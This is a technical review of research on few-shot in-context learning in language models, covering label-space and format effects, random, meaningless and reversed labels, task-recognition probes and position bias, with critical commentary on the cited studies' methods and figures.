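Mistral-7B's results on TREC illustrate this. The dataset has 500 test questions, which the model must sort by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or a number. Without examples, Mistral gave a valid label to only 47 questions and was right on 30. With five random examples, it gave about 430 valid labels and was right on about 325. The split attributes 285 of the roughly 295 additional correct answers to label space, 4 to form and 9 to discrimination.

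The effect was smaller on most other datasets. The table gives average gains in percentage points over all nine datasets, or seven for LLaMA-2, whose safety training interfered with the two hate-speech tests.

| Model | Total gain | Label space | Form | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.3 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 14.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 8.9 | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
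| LLaMA-2-13B Chat | 17.0 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

By definition, the three parts should add up to the total, but the published averages fall short by 0.4 to 4.3 points. The overall conclusion still holds, because even if every missing point belonged to discrimination, label space and form together would account for more of the gain in all four models. The shortfall does matter for some individual datasets. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, ChatGPT gained 36.3 points, but the published parts add up to only 18.6. If the rest was discrimination, the examples mainly helped ChatGPT compare the sentences.

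Long and colleagues then replaced every label in the examples with an incorrect one. The share of outputs that became valid hardly changed for most models, falling from 18.7% to 18.3% for ChatGPT. The largest drop was 2.6 points, for Mistral. Discrimination fell in all four models, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Long and colleagues conclude that wrong labels damage discrimination but leave the benefits for label space and form intact.

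That is right about whether answers are valid, but a valid answer can still be wrong. On TREC, wrong labels in the examples cut ChatGPT's gain from 21.4 points to 12.1, although they made just as many outputs valid as correct labels did. Lower discrimination explains about half of the loss. The rest presumably came from outputs that the examples changed into valid but incorrect labels.

The models also copied the form of the examples when they wrote longer texts. On SamSum, a set of dialogues to summarize, five examples raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's score for word overlap with a human summary from 26.4 to 32.3. When the example summaries used more formal language, the score was only 27.6, so most of the gain in overlap depended on the style of the examples.

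### Knowing the answer but not the letter

Multiple-choice questions pose a similar problem, because a model may know the answer but fail to give it as a letter. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two ways of asking such questions. The letter layout lists the options and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D:

```
Context: A woman fills a kettle and turns it on. Once the water boils, she
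A. pours it into a teapot.
B. paints the fence.
C. boards a train.
D. folds a map.
Completion:
```

The full-text layout doesn't show the options. It gives the model only the unfinished text and calculates how probable each ending is as a continuation, adjusted for length:

```
A woman fills a kettle and turns it on. Once the water boils, she
```

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks. These are average accuracies without demonstrations for six of them:

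| Benchmark | What it tests | Letter | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Practical physical knowledge | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 58.1% | 65.6% |

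The full-text score on MMLU is low because many of its questions ask which of the following statements is true, and the full-text layout doesn't list the statements. On HellaSwag, the models did little better with letters than the 25% expected from guessing, although their full-text scores show that they could usually identify the most plausible ending.

The same models successfully connected letters with options on MMLU, so the problem here may be the prompt. It contains no question, and after "Completion:" a model could reasonably write out the ending instead of a letter. Restricted scoring would hide this because it compares only the letters' probabilities, which might all be tiny. If so, the models had inferred that they should continue the text, but not that they should answer with a letter.

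Demonstrations helped much more in the layout that suited the benchmark less, as expected if they showed the model what kind of answer to give, but ten were often not enough to make the two layouts equally accurate. Lee and colleagues also had people label questions by which layout seemed more natural, then trained a classifier on those labels to choose a layout for each question. This was usually less accurate than using the better layout for every question, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA, another science benchmark.

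A classifier trained on the models' own successes did better, with average gains of 5.7 to 7.4 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. These gains may be inflated, because the classifier's input also included the index of the answer. If that was the correct answer, the input contained information that would not be available in normal use.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tested whether models could solve the same question in different formats. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each version. They counted a version as solved if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four.

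The gap between those figures exaggerates how often the model knew an answer and couldn't express it. Someone tossing a coin would get at least two of three true/false wordings right half the time, and so would count as solving half of the questions in at least one form. Some rewrites may also have changed the answer. People who checked a sample judged that about 8% had not preserved it.

The training experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B further on separate questions, either in all four forms or only as multiple choice. The multiple-choice set in this comparison was about half the size of the four-form set.

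| GLM4-9B | Solved in all four forms | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.1% | 47.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 12.1% | 53.2% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| All four forms | 19.6% | 52.7% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple choice and left the open-question score unchanged, whereas training on all four forms raised that score by 7.6 points. The size of the training set does not explain the difference, because when Liu and colleagues rewrote only 30% of the training questions in all four forms and matched the amount of data, the model still solved 17.0% to 17.8% in every form. Some of the original errors must therefore have come from the form of the question. But even after the full training, the model failed about two thirds of the open questions, probably in most cases because it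 lacked the knowledge. Larger models had less of a problem before any extra training. GLM4-32B, for example, already solved 26.0% in all four forms.

### Valid answers to the wrong task

A layout can lower accuracy because the model fails to infer the task or because it gets only the form of the answer wrong. Long and colleagues' split partly distinguishes these causes. For the review "A cheerful story, ruined by terrible acting", which the model should label "negative", the table shows five possible mistakes and, for each, the part of the split that would include the gain if an example corrected it.

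| Output | What the model did | Right task? | Part of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "negatively" | Gave the right verdict in an unexpected form | Yes | Form |
| "neutral" | Allowed for a third verdict | Yes | Label space |
| "comedy" | Named the genre | No | Label space |
| "positive" | Judged the mood of the story | No | Discrimination |
| "positive" | Misjudged the review | Yes | Discrimination |

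A gain in label space can therefore mean that the examples revealed the task, or only the list of permitted answers. The same ambiguity applies to Mistral's 285 rescued answers on TREC. Mistral may have been answering the questions instead of sorting them, or it may have been sorting them into its own categories. An instruction that listed the labels raised its accuracy to 67.3%, slightly more than the 65.1% it reached with examples. But a list that includes "location" and "numeric value" also reveals the task.

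The two "positive" answers are harder to separate because both are valid labels but incorrect. An experimenter would need many reviews in which the mood of the story conflicts with the verdict on the film, and as many in which they agree. If the errors occur mostly in the conflicting reviews, the model is probably judging the mood. If they are equally common in both groups, the model is more likely attempting the right task and doing it badly.

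## Wrong, meaningless and reversed labels

Changing the layout of a prompt leaves its examples correct. To find out how much a model uses the pairing of inputs with labels, researchers have kept the layout and changed the labels instead. Their experiments are easiest to compare on a single sentiment prompt, shown here with correct labels:

```
Review: A joy from start to finish.
Sentiment: positive

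Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I would watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Dull, loud and far too long.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I loved every minute.
Sentiment:
```

The last review is favorable, so the answer should be "positive". A model can get there by task recognition: the prompt contains reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", so it is probably about sentiment, which the model learned in training. It can also get there by task learning, if it works out from the pairs that praise goes with one word and complaints go with the other. Correct labels cannot distinguish these routes, because both lead to the same answer. Three changes to the labels can:

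| Labels in the examples | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from following the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | no consistent answer |
| Meaningless (1 for praise, 0 for complaints) | a guess between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | positive | negative |

### Random labels

```
Review: A joy from start to finish.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The jokes fall flat.
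Sentiment: negative

Review: I would watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Dull, loud and far too long.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I loved every minute.
Sentiment:
```

Here a coin toss decided each label, so the pairs contain no information about sentiment. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues compared such prompts with correctly labeled ones on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points depending on the model, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. With some exceptions, randomly labeled examples were still much better than no examples.

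The paper's total of 12 models counts each of six models twice, once for each scoring method that Min and colleagues used. Direct scoring compares the probability of each label given the review, while channel scoring compares the probability of the review given each label. They tested the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the datasets.

Some models did well even when every label in the examples was wrong. MetaICL, a small model further trained to do tasks from examples, kept 92% of the gain it got from examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

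If correct pairs contributed so little, something else about the examples must have been helping. Min and colleagues changed the other features one at a time on nine of the datasets:

| Feature | Change to the examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Random sentences from an unrelated source replace the inputs | Loss of 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with direct scoring |
| Label space | Random English words replace the labels | Loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
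| Format | Only the inputs remain, or only the labels | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

The label words mattered a lot when the model had to predict one of them, and very little when channel scoring supplied them. Much of the benefit of examples may therefore come from showing which words can be answers. Long and colleagues split the few-shot gain into three parts and attribute most of it to label space and form, which supports this conclusion.

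*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", with the answer "dog" or "cat". In one condition, Liu replaced the eight labels with nonsense words from a set of five (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). Four models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", even when "dog" was the right answer. Restricted scoring would have missed this because it would have compared "dog" only with "cat".

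Liu argues that the result is inconsistent with the Bayesian theory of in-context learning because varied nonsense should give a Bayesian reasoner no information. That objection seems weak, since the task "write one of these five words" fits all eight examples and "name the animal" fits none. A Bayesian reasoner would therefore have good reason to prefer the nonsense labels.

### When correct labels do matter

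Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, disputed how far the random-label result generalizes. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the examples and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

Across 17 classification datasets, the slope β₁ was as high as 0.309, meaning that each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Random labels are wrong half the time in a two-way task, so at that slope they would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues reported.

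Much of this disagreement comes from differences in method. Yoo and colleagues used direct scoring and measured plain accuracy. Wrong labels had a much smaller effect when they followed one of the earlier paper's experiments, using channel scoring, a different measure of performance and only five datasets.

The slopes for individual datasets also varied widely around the averages. Some were slightly negative, while the slope for one hate-speech dataset reached 0.815. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by up to 80 points depending on whether the example labels were all correct or all wrong.

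Part of that gap may come from a bias toward the label that appears most often in the prompt. The hate-speech dataset has many more items of one class than the other, so reversing the labels also changes which label is most frequent. A model with this bias would lose accuracy even if it ignored how inputs were paired with labels. To check this, Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label in the examples for the unbalanced datasets. The average slope was lower but still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J. Calibration also reduced the effect of wrong labels and generally raised accuracy.

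More important for explaining few-shot errors, the slope was small mainly where the models did badly anyway. On datasets with a slope below 0.1, they struggled to achieve meaningful accuracy even with correct labels. A model that is already guessing loses little accuracy when the examples are misleading. A small average loss from random labels can therefore reflect both tasks that the models recognized without needing the pairs and tasks that they could not do at all.

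Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argued that accuracy is also too coarse a measure, because it records which label a model rated most probable but not by how much. They measured the average log probability that a model gave to the correct label, for every number of examples from zero up to the model's limit.

On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, random labels lowered this measure by 0.51 for LLaMA-2-70B, a fall of about 40% in the typical probability of the correct label. A probability of 0.90 for "positive", for example, would fall to 0.54. The model would still choose "positive", so accuracy would not change, but the model would be close to undecided. LLaMA-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine datasets, with drops ranging from 0.04 on MRPC, a paraphrase test, to 0.80 on AG News, a topic classification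 task. Smaller models usually did worse too, if they could do the task with correct labels.

Kossen and colleagues offer further reasons why Min and colleagues found only small losses. Most of the earlier experiments used 16 examples, and Kossen and colleagues found that the loss grows with more examples. Min and colleagues had tried other numbers of examples and found a consistently small loss, but only with two models of at most 6 billion weights. Larger models reacted more strongly in the new experiments, and Min and colleagues had tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

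Some small recent models are also sensitive to wrong labels, so size does not fully explain the effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested models with about 1 billion weights on 16 classification datasets. Adding examples lowered accuracy when at most a quarter of the labels were correct, but raised it for all but two of the models when three quarters were correct.

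However, lower accuracy with random labels is not necessarily a failure of inference, because an uncertain answer is a reasonable way to continue a random pattern. Kossen and colleagues mention that a capable model might detect the randomness and imitate it.

When a model stays accurate with random labels, it must have identified the task from something other than the input-label pairs, such as the inputs, the label words or the wording of the prompt. Recognizing a familiar task is therefore often enough, but this doesn't show that failed recognition causes most of the remaining errors. Suppose a model scores 70% with correct labels and 68% with random ones. Correct pairs added two points, but the comparison doesn't explain why the other 30% of answers were wrong. The model may have recognized the task every time and been unable to do the harder items, or it may have favored one label.

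### Meaningless labels

```
Text: A joy from start to finish.
Label: 1

Text: The jokes fall flat.
Label: 0

Text: I would watch it again tomorrow.
Label: 1

Text: Dull, loud and far too long.
Label: 0

Text: I loved every minute.
Label:
```

In this version, the pairs are consistent but the labels have no useful meaning of their own. The prompt also omits the word "Sentiment", which would reveal the task, so a model that ignores the pairs can only guess.

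Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as digits on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT base models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Models can associate digits with particular classes ("0" with "negative", for example), so the researchers randomly reassigned the digits to classes for every query.

They treat accuracy with random labels as a measure of task recognition. A model that relies on recognition alone should satisfy

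P(label | query, pairs) = P(label | query, inputs, labels)

where the right side leaves out the pairing. Shuffling the labels would make no difference to such a model. If it still beats guessing, it must be using a mapping that it learned in training.

With abstract labels, the model has to learn from the pairs which digit to give, so Pan and colleagues use accuracy in this condition to measure task learning.

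Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of examples rose. Even the smallest models did better than guessing with these labels. With eight examples, the 350-million-weight GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing, and the OPT model of the same size about 5 points above. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. For the largest models with 32 examples, it was well above accuracy with random labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B needed only 16 examples to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, but LLaMA-65B did not match its accuracy with correct labels.

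The rise was steeper for sentiment than for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a harder task. Digits and letters also worked better than symbols such as "@" and "#". Yoo and colleagues had also found, on eight datasets, that consistent but meaningless labels beat random ones, and that digits and letters did better than random words. They suggest that a random word may bring in misleading associations.

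It is less certain that the flat results mean recognition itself stops improving with size, because random labels may not isolate recognition in a large model. If the model learns from pairs, random pairs will teach it noise, and that harm could cancel out better recognition. This is quite plausible, since Kossen and colleagues observed that larger models react more strongly to random labels.

Pan and colleagues also caution that in task learning, a model might connect the pattern in the examples to a concept from its training, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. In the prompt above, a model that already understands sentiment only has to discover that 1 goes with praise, and one clear example is enough for that. Success with abstract labels shows that the model used the pairs, but it already knew the difference between praise and complaint.

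A stronger test would use a distinction that the model could not have seen in training. Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages between two of the paper's authors, and asked models to identify who wrote each message. The models may have known about authorship identification in general, but they could not have known these writers' styles. All but one did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2 improved with more examples and at larger model sizes. This is good evidence that some models can learn a mapping from the prompt, at least when the pattern is not too subtle.

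In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues replaced the ordinary labels on seven tasks with "foo" and "bar", usually giving 16 examples of each class. This reduced accuracy far more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the 540-billion version did much better. The largest models could even learn from examples alone a numerical rule for separating two classes.

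Instruction tuning also raised the 8-billion-weight PaLM's score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the 62-billion-weight base model. Task recognition and task learning may also depend on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to different attention heads.

These results suggest that some few-shot errors come from unclear labels and are easy to fix. A model that does well with "positive" and "negative" but badly with 1 and 0 can judge reviews. It has failed to work out what the digits stand for, so descriptive labels should help. If it does badly with both, renaming the labels may help very little.

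### Reversed labels

```
Review: A joy from start to finish.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I would watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Dull, loud and far too long.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I loved every minute.
Sentiment:
```

Every label is now wrong by the ordinary meaning of the words, but the pairs are consistent. A model that follows the examples will answer "negative", while one that relies on what it learned in training will answer "positive".

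Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A score below 50% on a two-way task therefore means that the model has started to follow the reversed labels. With all labels reversed, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all of its usual answers would have given 9.7%, so the model reversed most of them. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

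Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned in training, but they count GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, as small because it behaved like the smaller models. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Differences in training may matter as much as size.

Instruction tuning helped models learn from meaningless labels but made them less likely to follow reversed ones. When the examples had reversed labels, the accuracy of PaLM base models, measured against the original labels, fell to as low as 31%, but none of the instruction-tuned versions fell below guessing. The extra training seems to strengthen both the use of example pairs and the reliance on a label's ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meaning prevails when they conflict.

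Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models do not change their predictions when labels are reversed. In their tests, which used many more examples, models with as few as 7 billion weights learned reversed labels well enough to beat guessing. But the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and this difference levelled off instead of shrinking toward zero. An instruction explaining the reversal helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as the number of examples grew.

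They also changed the rule partway through a prompt. Some prompts started with ordinary labels and then had an equal number of reversed ones, while others used the opposite order. The models tended to follow whichever rule was nearer the query. A few misleading examples can therefore do more harm at the end of a prompt than at the beginning.

### Small models and reversed labels since 2025

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, November 2025) repeats the claim that small models cannot reverse labels. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, with up to eight examples. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was zero for every model and task. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label. The two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the reversed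 examples perfectly.

The accuracy figures are more informative. These are for SST-2, again marked by the ordinary meaning of the labels:

| Model | No examples | 8 correct examples | 1 reversed example | 8 reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 63.8% | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% |
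| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% |

Krishna Kumar excluded answers that matched neither label, so every answer that didn't match the original label followed the reversed rule. With eight reversed examples, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the reversed rule 62.6% of the time, which is far from perfect but shows some ability to change. Its accuracy on the original labels was also still falling steeply, from 66.4% with four reversed examples to 37.4% with eight. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for two-way tasks, so a fair test of whether small models can reverse their labels would need longer prompts.

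One example with a reversed label raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy from 48.9% to 84.0%, almost the same as with eight correct examples. A wrong label cannot have taught the model the right mapping. The example may have made the task clearer or removed a preference for one label, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

The prompts also contained a written instruction to classify each review as POS or NEG, which conflicts with the examples when their labels are reversed. A model that still labels good reviews POS is following the instruction, which is a sensible way to resolve the conflict, and it may have inferred the reversed task too. This may partly explain why the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the reversed labels less often than its base version did.

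With more than two labels, a model can also give answers that fit neither the original labeling nor the changed one. Krishna Kumar shifted the four topic labels in AG News by one place, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. After eight such examples, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the true topic 43.9% of the time, the shifted one 20.8% of the time, and neither about 35% of the time. The examples had disrupted the model's usual classification without teaching it the new labeling, so these errors look more like confusion than a preference for the labels' ordinary meanings.

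Wang and colleagues were more optimistic after testing models of about 1 billion weights. The models included transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier words; state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text; and hybrids of the two. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Wang's team changed the answer key to match the new labels. All the models scored higher with examples than without, which the researchers take as evidence that every design can learn unfamiliar associations from a prompt.

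Their measure, the gain over a model given no examples, makes the task look easier than it is. Without examples, a model gives ordinary answers, nearly all of which count as wrong under a reversed key. If reversed examples reduce it to guessing, its score on a two-way task rises toward 50% even though it hasn't learned the reversed rule. Mamba2 and Zamba2 gained little or nothing from ordinary labels but did gain from reversed ones, which could reflect this lower starting point. Their gains show that the examples affected their answers, but don't establish that they learned the reversed rule.

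A larger model can have the same trouble. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2-27B whether a series of steps led back to the starting point. In the reversed version of the task, the model had to answer "No" if the steps did and "Yes" if they did not. It struggled severely when it had only examples in the prompt.

Bornschein and colleagues think the model was solving the puzzles but had not picked up the reversal. With few examples, a model that solves a puzzle and gives the ordinary answer scores lower on the reversed task than one that guesses. If they are right, the model's low score is a sign that it can solve the puzzles, although someone who saw only that score would think it was bad at following directions.

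Fine-tuning the model on the reversed task, either on single puzzles or on prompts that contained several solved puzzles, worked much better than only adding examples to the prompt. Training on the few-shot prompts worked best. It was also the best method on average across 23 tasks with ordinary labels, so its advantage is not specific to overcoming a label's usual meaning. A written warning that all answers were reversed significantly improved both fine-tuned versions.

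*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that take images as input. When examples lead a model to replace a habitual answer with one that fits the picture, the paper takes this as a sign that the model already had the visual ability. On this interpretation, examples can correct an error without teaching the model a new visual skill.

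Benchmarks rarely use labels that contradict their ordinary meaning, so this conflict probably explains few of the usual few-shot errors. The conflict is more likely in specialized work, such as medical testing, where "positive" can mean that a test has found a disease. Neutral labels may be safer in such cases, since Kossen and colleagues found that models learned the labels A and B faster than reversed labels, and that swapping the two letters made no difference.

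## Question types and emotions: tasks the tested models did not recognize

Random or reversed labels no longer fit the familiar task, so it is no surprise when a model fails to recognize it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, argued that models also fail to recognize some tasks when every example is correct. Their main cases were TREC, the question-sorting dataset, and EmoContext, which sorts chat messages into "happy", "sad", "angry" and "others". One of their TREC prompts had a single example:

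```
Sentence: Who killed Gandhi?
Label: Human

Sentence: What is a fear of shadows?
Label:
```

The right label is "Description", the class TREC uses for descriptions and abstract concepts.

### Looking for the name of the task

Zhao and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of the task. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's state by the matrix that normally turns the final state into word predictions. This ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer. They applied it at the label of the last example, because earlier research had found that label words collect information about their examples and that later layers use this information to form the answer. They then chose a word that represents the task and calculated its peak inverse rank:

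PIR = highest value, over all layers, of 1 / (rank of the task word)

A value of 1 means that the task word ranked first in at least one layer. Rank 12 gives 0.083, and rank 1,000 gives 0.001. Their main illustration was a prompt about capitals:

```
Word: France Label: Paris
Word: Germany Label: Berlin
Word: Italy Label:
```

In layer 17 of Llama-2-7B, the word "capital" ranked first at "Berlin", so the measure was 1. When "bar" replaced "Paris" and "foo" replaced "Berlin", the measure at "foo" fell to about 0.

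The low value makes sense, since "bar" and "foo" are not capitals. The high value is less informative, because the model might associate "Berlin" after "Germany" with "capital" in almost any text. A better control would keep "Berlin" but change the task, for example by listing each country's largest city (Australia → Sydney, Germany → Berlin). If "capital" still ranked first at "Berlin", the measure would be detecting the association between the two words rather than the task.

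To decide which tasks models could recognize, Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one prompt from each of five datasets, with one correct example in each:

| Dataset | Example | Task word | Peak inverse rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | Germany → Berlin | "capital" | 1 |
| Colors of objects | Apple → Red | "color" | 1 |
| SST-2 movie reviews | A phrase about nothing happening → negative | "positive" | 1 |
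| TREC | Who killed Gandhi? → Human | "question" | Near 0 |
| EmoContext | A chatty goodbye → others | "emotion" | Near 0 |

They applied the resulting split to all eight of their models, from GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights, to Falcon-40B and its instruction-tuned version.

The choice of task word matters a lot here. For SST-2, the obvious word, "sentiment", did not show up clearly, so Zhao and colleagues accepted "positive" instead. Because "positive" is the other label in the dataset and the opposite of "negative", it could rank highly through word association alone. They accepted no substitute for TREC's task word, "question", which describes the input. A model that had worked out the task might represent it as "type" or "category" instead.

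The EmoContext example also had the label "others", which doesn't name an emotion. A second test by Zhao and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They replaced each example with a correctly labeled copy of the query, so the labels were "Description" for TREC and "sad" for EmoContext. The measure stayed near 0 for both. This makes the result more credible, but it is still based on a handful of prompts and one task word per dataset.

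It is also unclear how low a value has to be to count as a failure. When Zhao and colleagues extended their analysis to translation, they used short Chinese sentences with English translations such as "They watch TV" and looked for "subject", "verb" and "object" at each English word. The peaks were about 0.004, 0.02 and 0.007, or ranks of roughly 250, 50 and 140. They counted these as support because each peak occurred at the matching word. Values that small would look like zero on the 0-to-1 scale they used for TREC.

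The logit lens can miss a task signal because developers don't train middle layers to produce readable words. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens, which addresses this by learning a separate correction for each layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that uncorrected readings can be especially unreliable in early layers. Peak inverse rank includes those layers in its search. A high peak inverse rank also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out. Testing that requires changing the internal state to see whether the answer changes.

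### One example and only one label

On TREC and EmoContext, every model did worse with one example than with none. On the three recognized tasks, one example helped a lot, and increasing the number to 12 added very little. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that one example is enough to identify a task the model already knows. In their account, the model can then rely on what it learned in training, and further examples only make it more confident about the task.

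However, the zero-shot prompts included a written instruction, which for TREC and EmoContext stated the task and listed every label. The prompts with one example had no instruction and showed only one label. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the model's top choice out of its whole vocabulary. In the prompt about the fear of shadows, the model therefore had to produce "Description" after seeing only "Human". A person who understood that the task was to sort questions might still have written "Definition" or "Thing".

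The recognized tasks hardly have this problem. Answering "Rome" for Italy or "yellow" for a banana doesn't require a list of labels, and the label "negative" strongly suggests "positive". The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect how easy the labels are to guess rather than whether the models recognized the task.

Another possible explanation is that base models mostly choose among the labels they have seen in the prompt, as Liu's experiments suggest. After one example labeled "Human", such a model might answer "Human" again. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing the models' wrong answers, but Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy for these prompts. A reply of "sciophobia", for example, would mean that the model was answering the question instead of classifying it.

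The neutral separators may also have made the tasks harder to recognize. Zhao and colleagues used "Sentence" and "Label" so that the model would have to infer the task from the examples alone. That makes sense for an experiment, but an ordinary prompt might use "Question" and "Answer type", which would give the model much more information about the task.

### Favoring the first label

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with prompts that showed every label. Each prompt had one example from each class (four for EmoContext and six for TREC) and an instruction that limited the possible answers without stating the task. The researchers chose examples that were unlike the query in both meaning and wording, and used equal numbers of queries from each class.

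Nearly all the models chose the first example's label far more often than the other labels. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models on Reuters-21578, a collection of news articles sorted into eight classes. The models chose the first example's label between 25% and 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an even spread.

This is better evidence than the one-example scores because the models no longer had to guess what the labels were, but it is not conclusive. Zhao and colleagues don't mention rotating the classes through the positions, and if the same class usually came first, a preference for that label would look like a preference for the position. On Reuters, all six models chose the seventh and eighth labels exactly 0% of the time. That is strange for a preference that should fade gradually, and Zhao and colleagues don't comment on it.

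The proposed cause is that models tend to attend heavily to the first few words of a text. But these prompts began with an instruction, so the first words did not belong to the first example. Other research has found that models instead prefer labels near the end of the prompt, and *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) lists this preference among the standard biases of few-shot prompting. A model might also recognize the task but be unsure about a particular question and fall back on a favored position, which would be a kind of label lean.

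### Copying a similar example

In the next experiment, one of 12 examples was the query itself with a wrong label. On TREC and EmoContext, the models often repeated the wrong label, and the largest ones almost always did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that when a model does not recognize the task, its accuracy depends on whether similar examples have the right label. They suggest that larger models copy more because they are better at spotting similar examples.

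An example that exactly repeats the query is an extreme case of similarity. Suppose a prompt labels "How tall is Mount Everest?" as "Location" and then asks the same question again. "Location" is a reasonable answer if the labeling scheme is unfamiliar. Copying the label shows that the examples had more influence than the labels' ordinary meanings, but a model could do so even if it recognized that the task was to sort questions.

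On the tasks the models did recognize, a wrong label on the copied query lowered accuracy with six examples. Smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label, while larger ones tended to give the correct answer.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues labeled a lime "gold" and then asked Llama-2-7B about a lime again. The word "color" ranked lower at "gold" than it had at the correct label, "green". In layer 20, the end of the prompt also attended more to "gold" than to any other label. They argue that the wrong label weakened the model's representation of the task and drew the model's attention. But gold is also a metal, so in any prompt the word may suggest "color" less strongly than "green" does.

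A separate experiment tested examples that were similar to the query but not identical. For a query such as "What is the capital of France?", one example was a paraphrase, another shared most of the query's words but asked for something else, such as the population, and a third was random. Each kind of example had its own arbitrary letter as a label, so the model's answer showed which kind it was following. Across four datasets, models followed both kinds of similar example much more often than the random one, and they followed the paraphrase slightly more often than the example with shared words.

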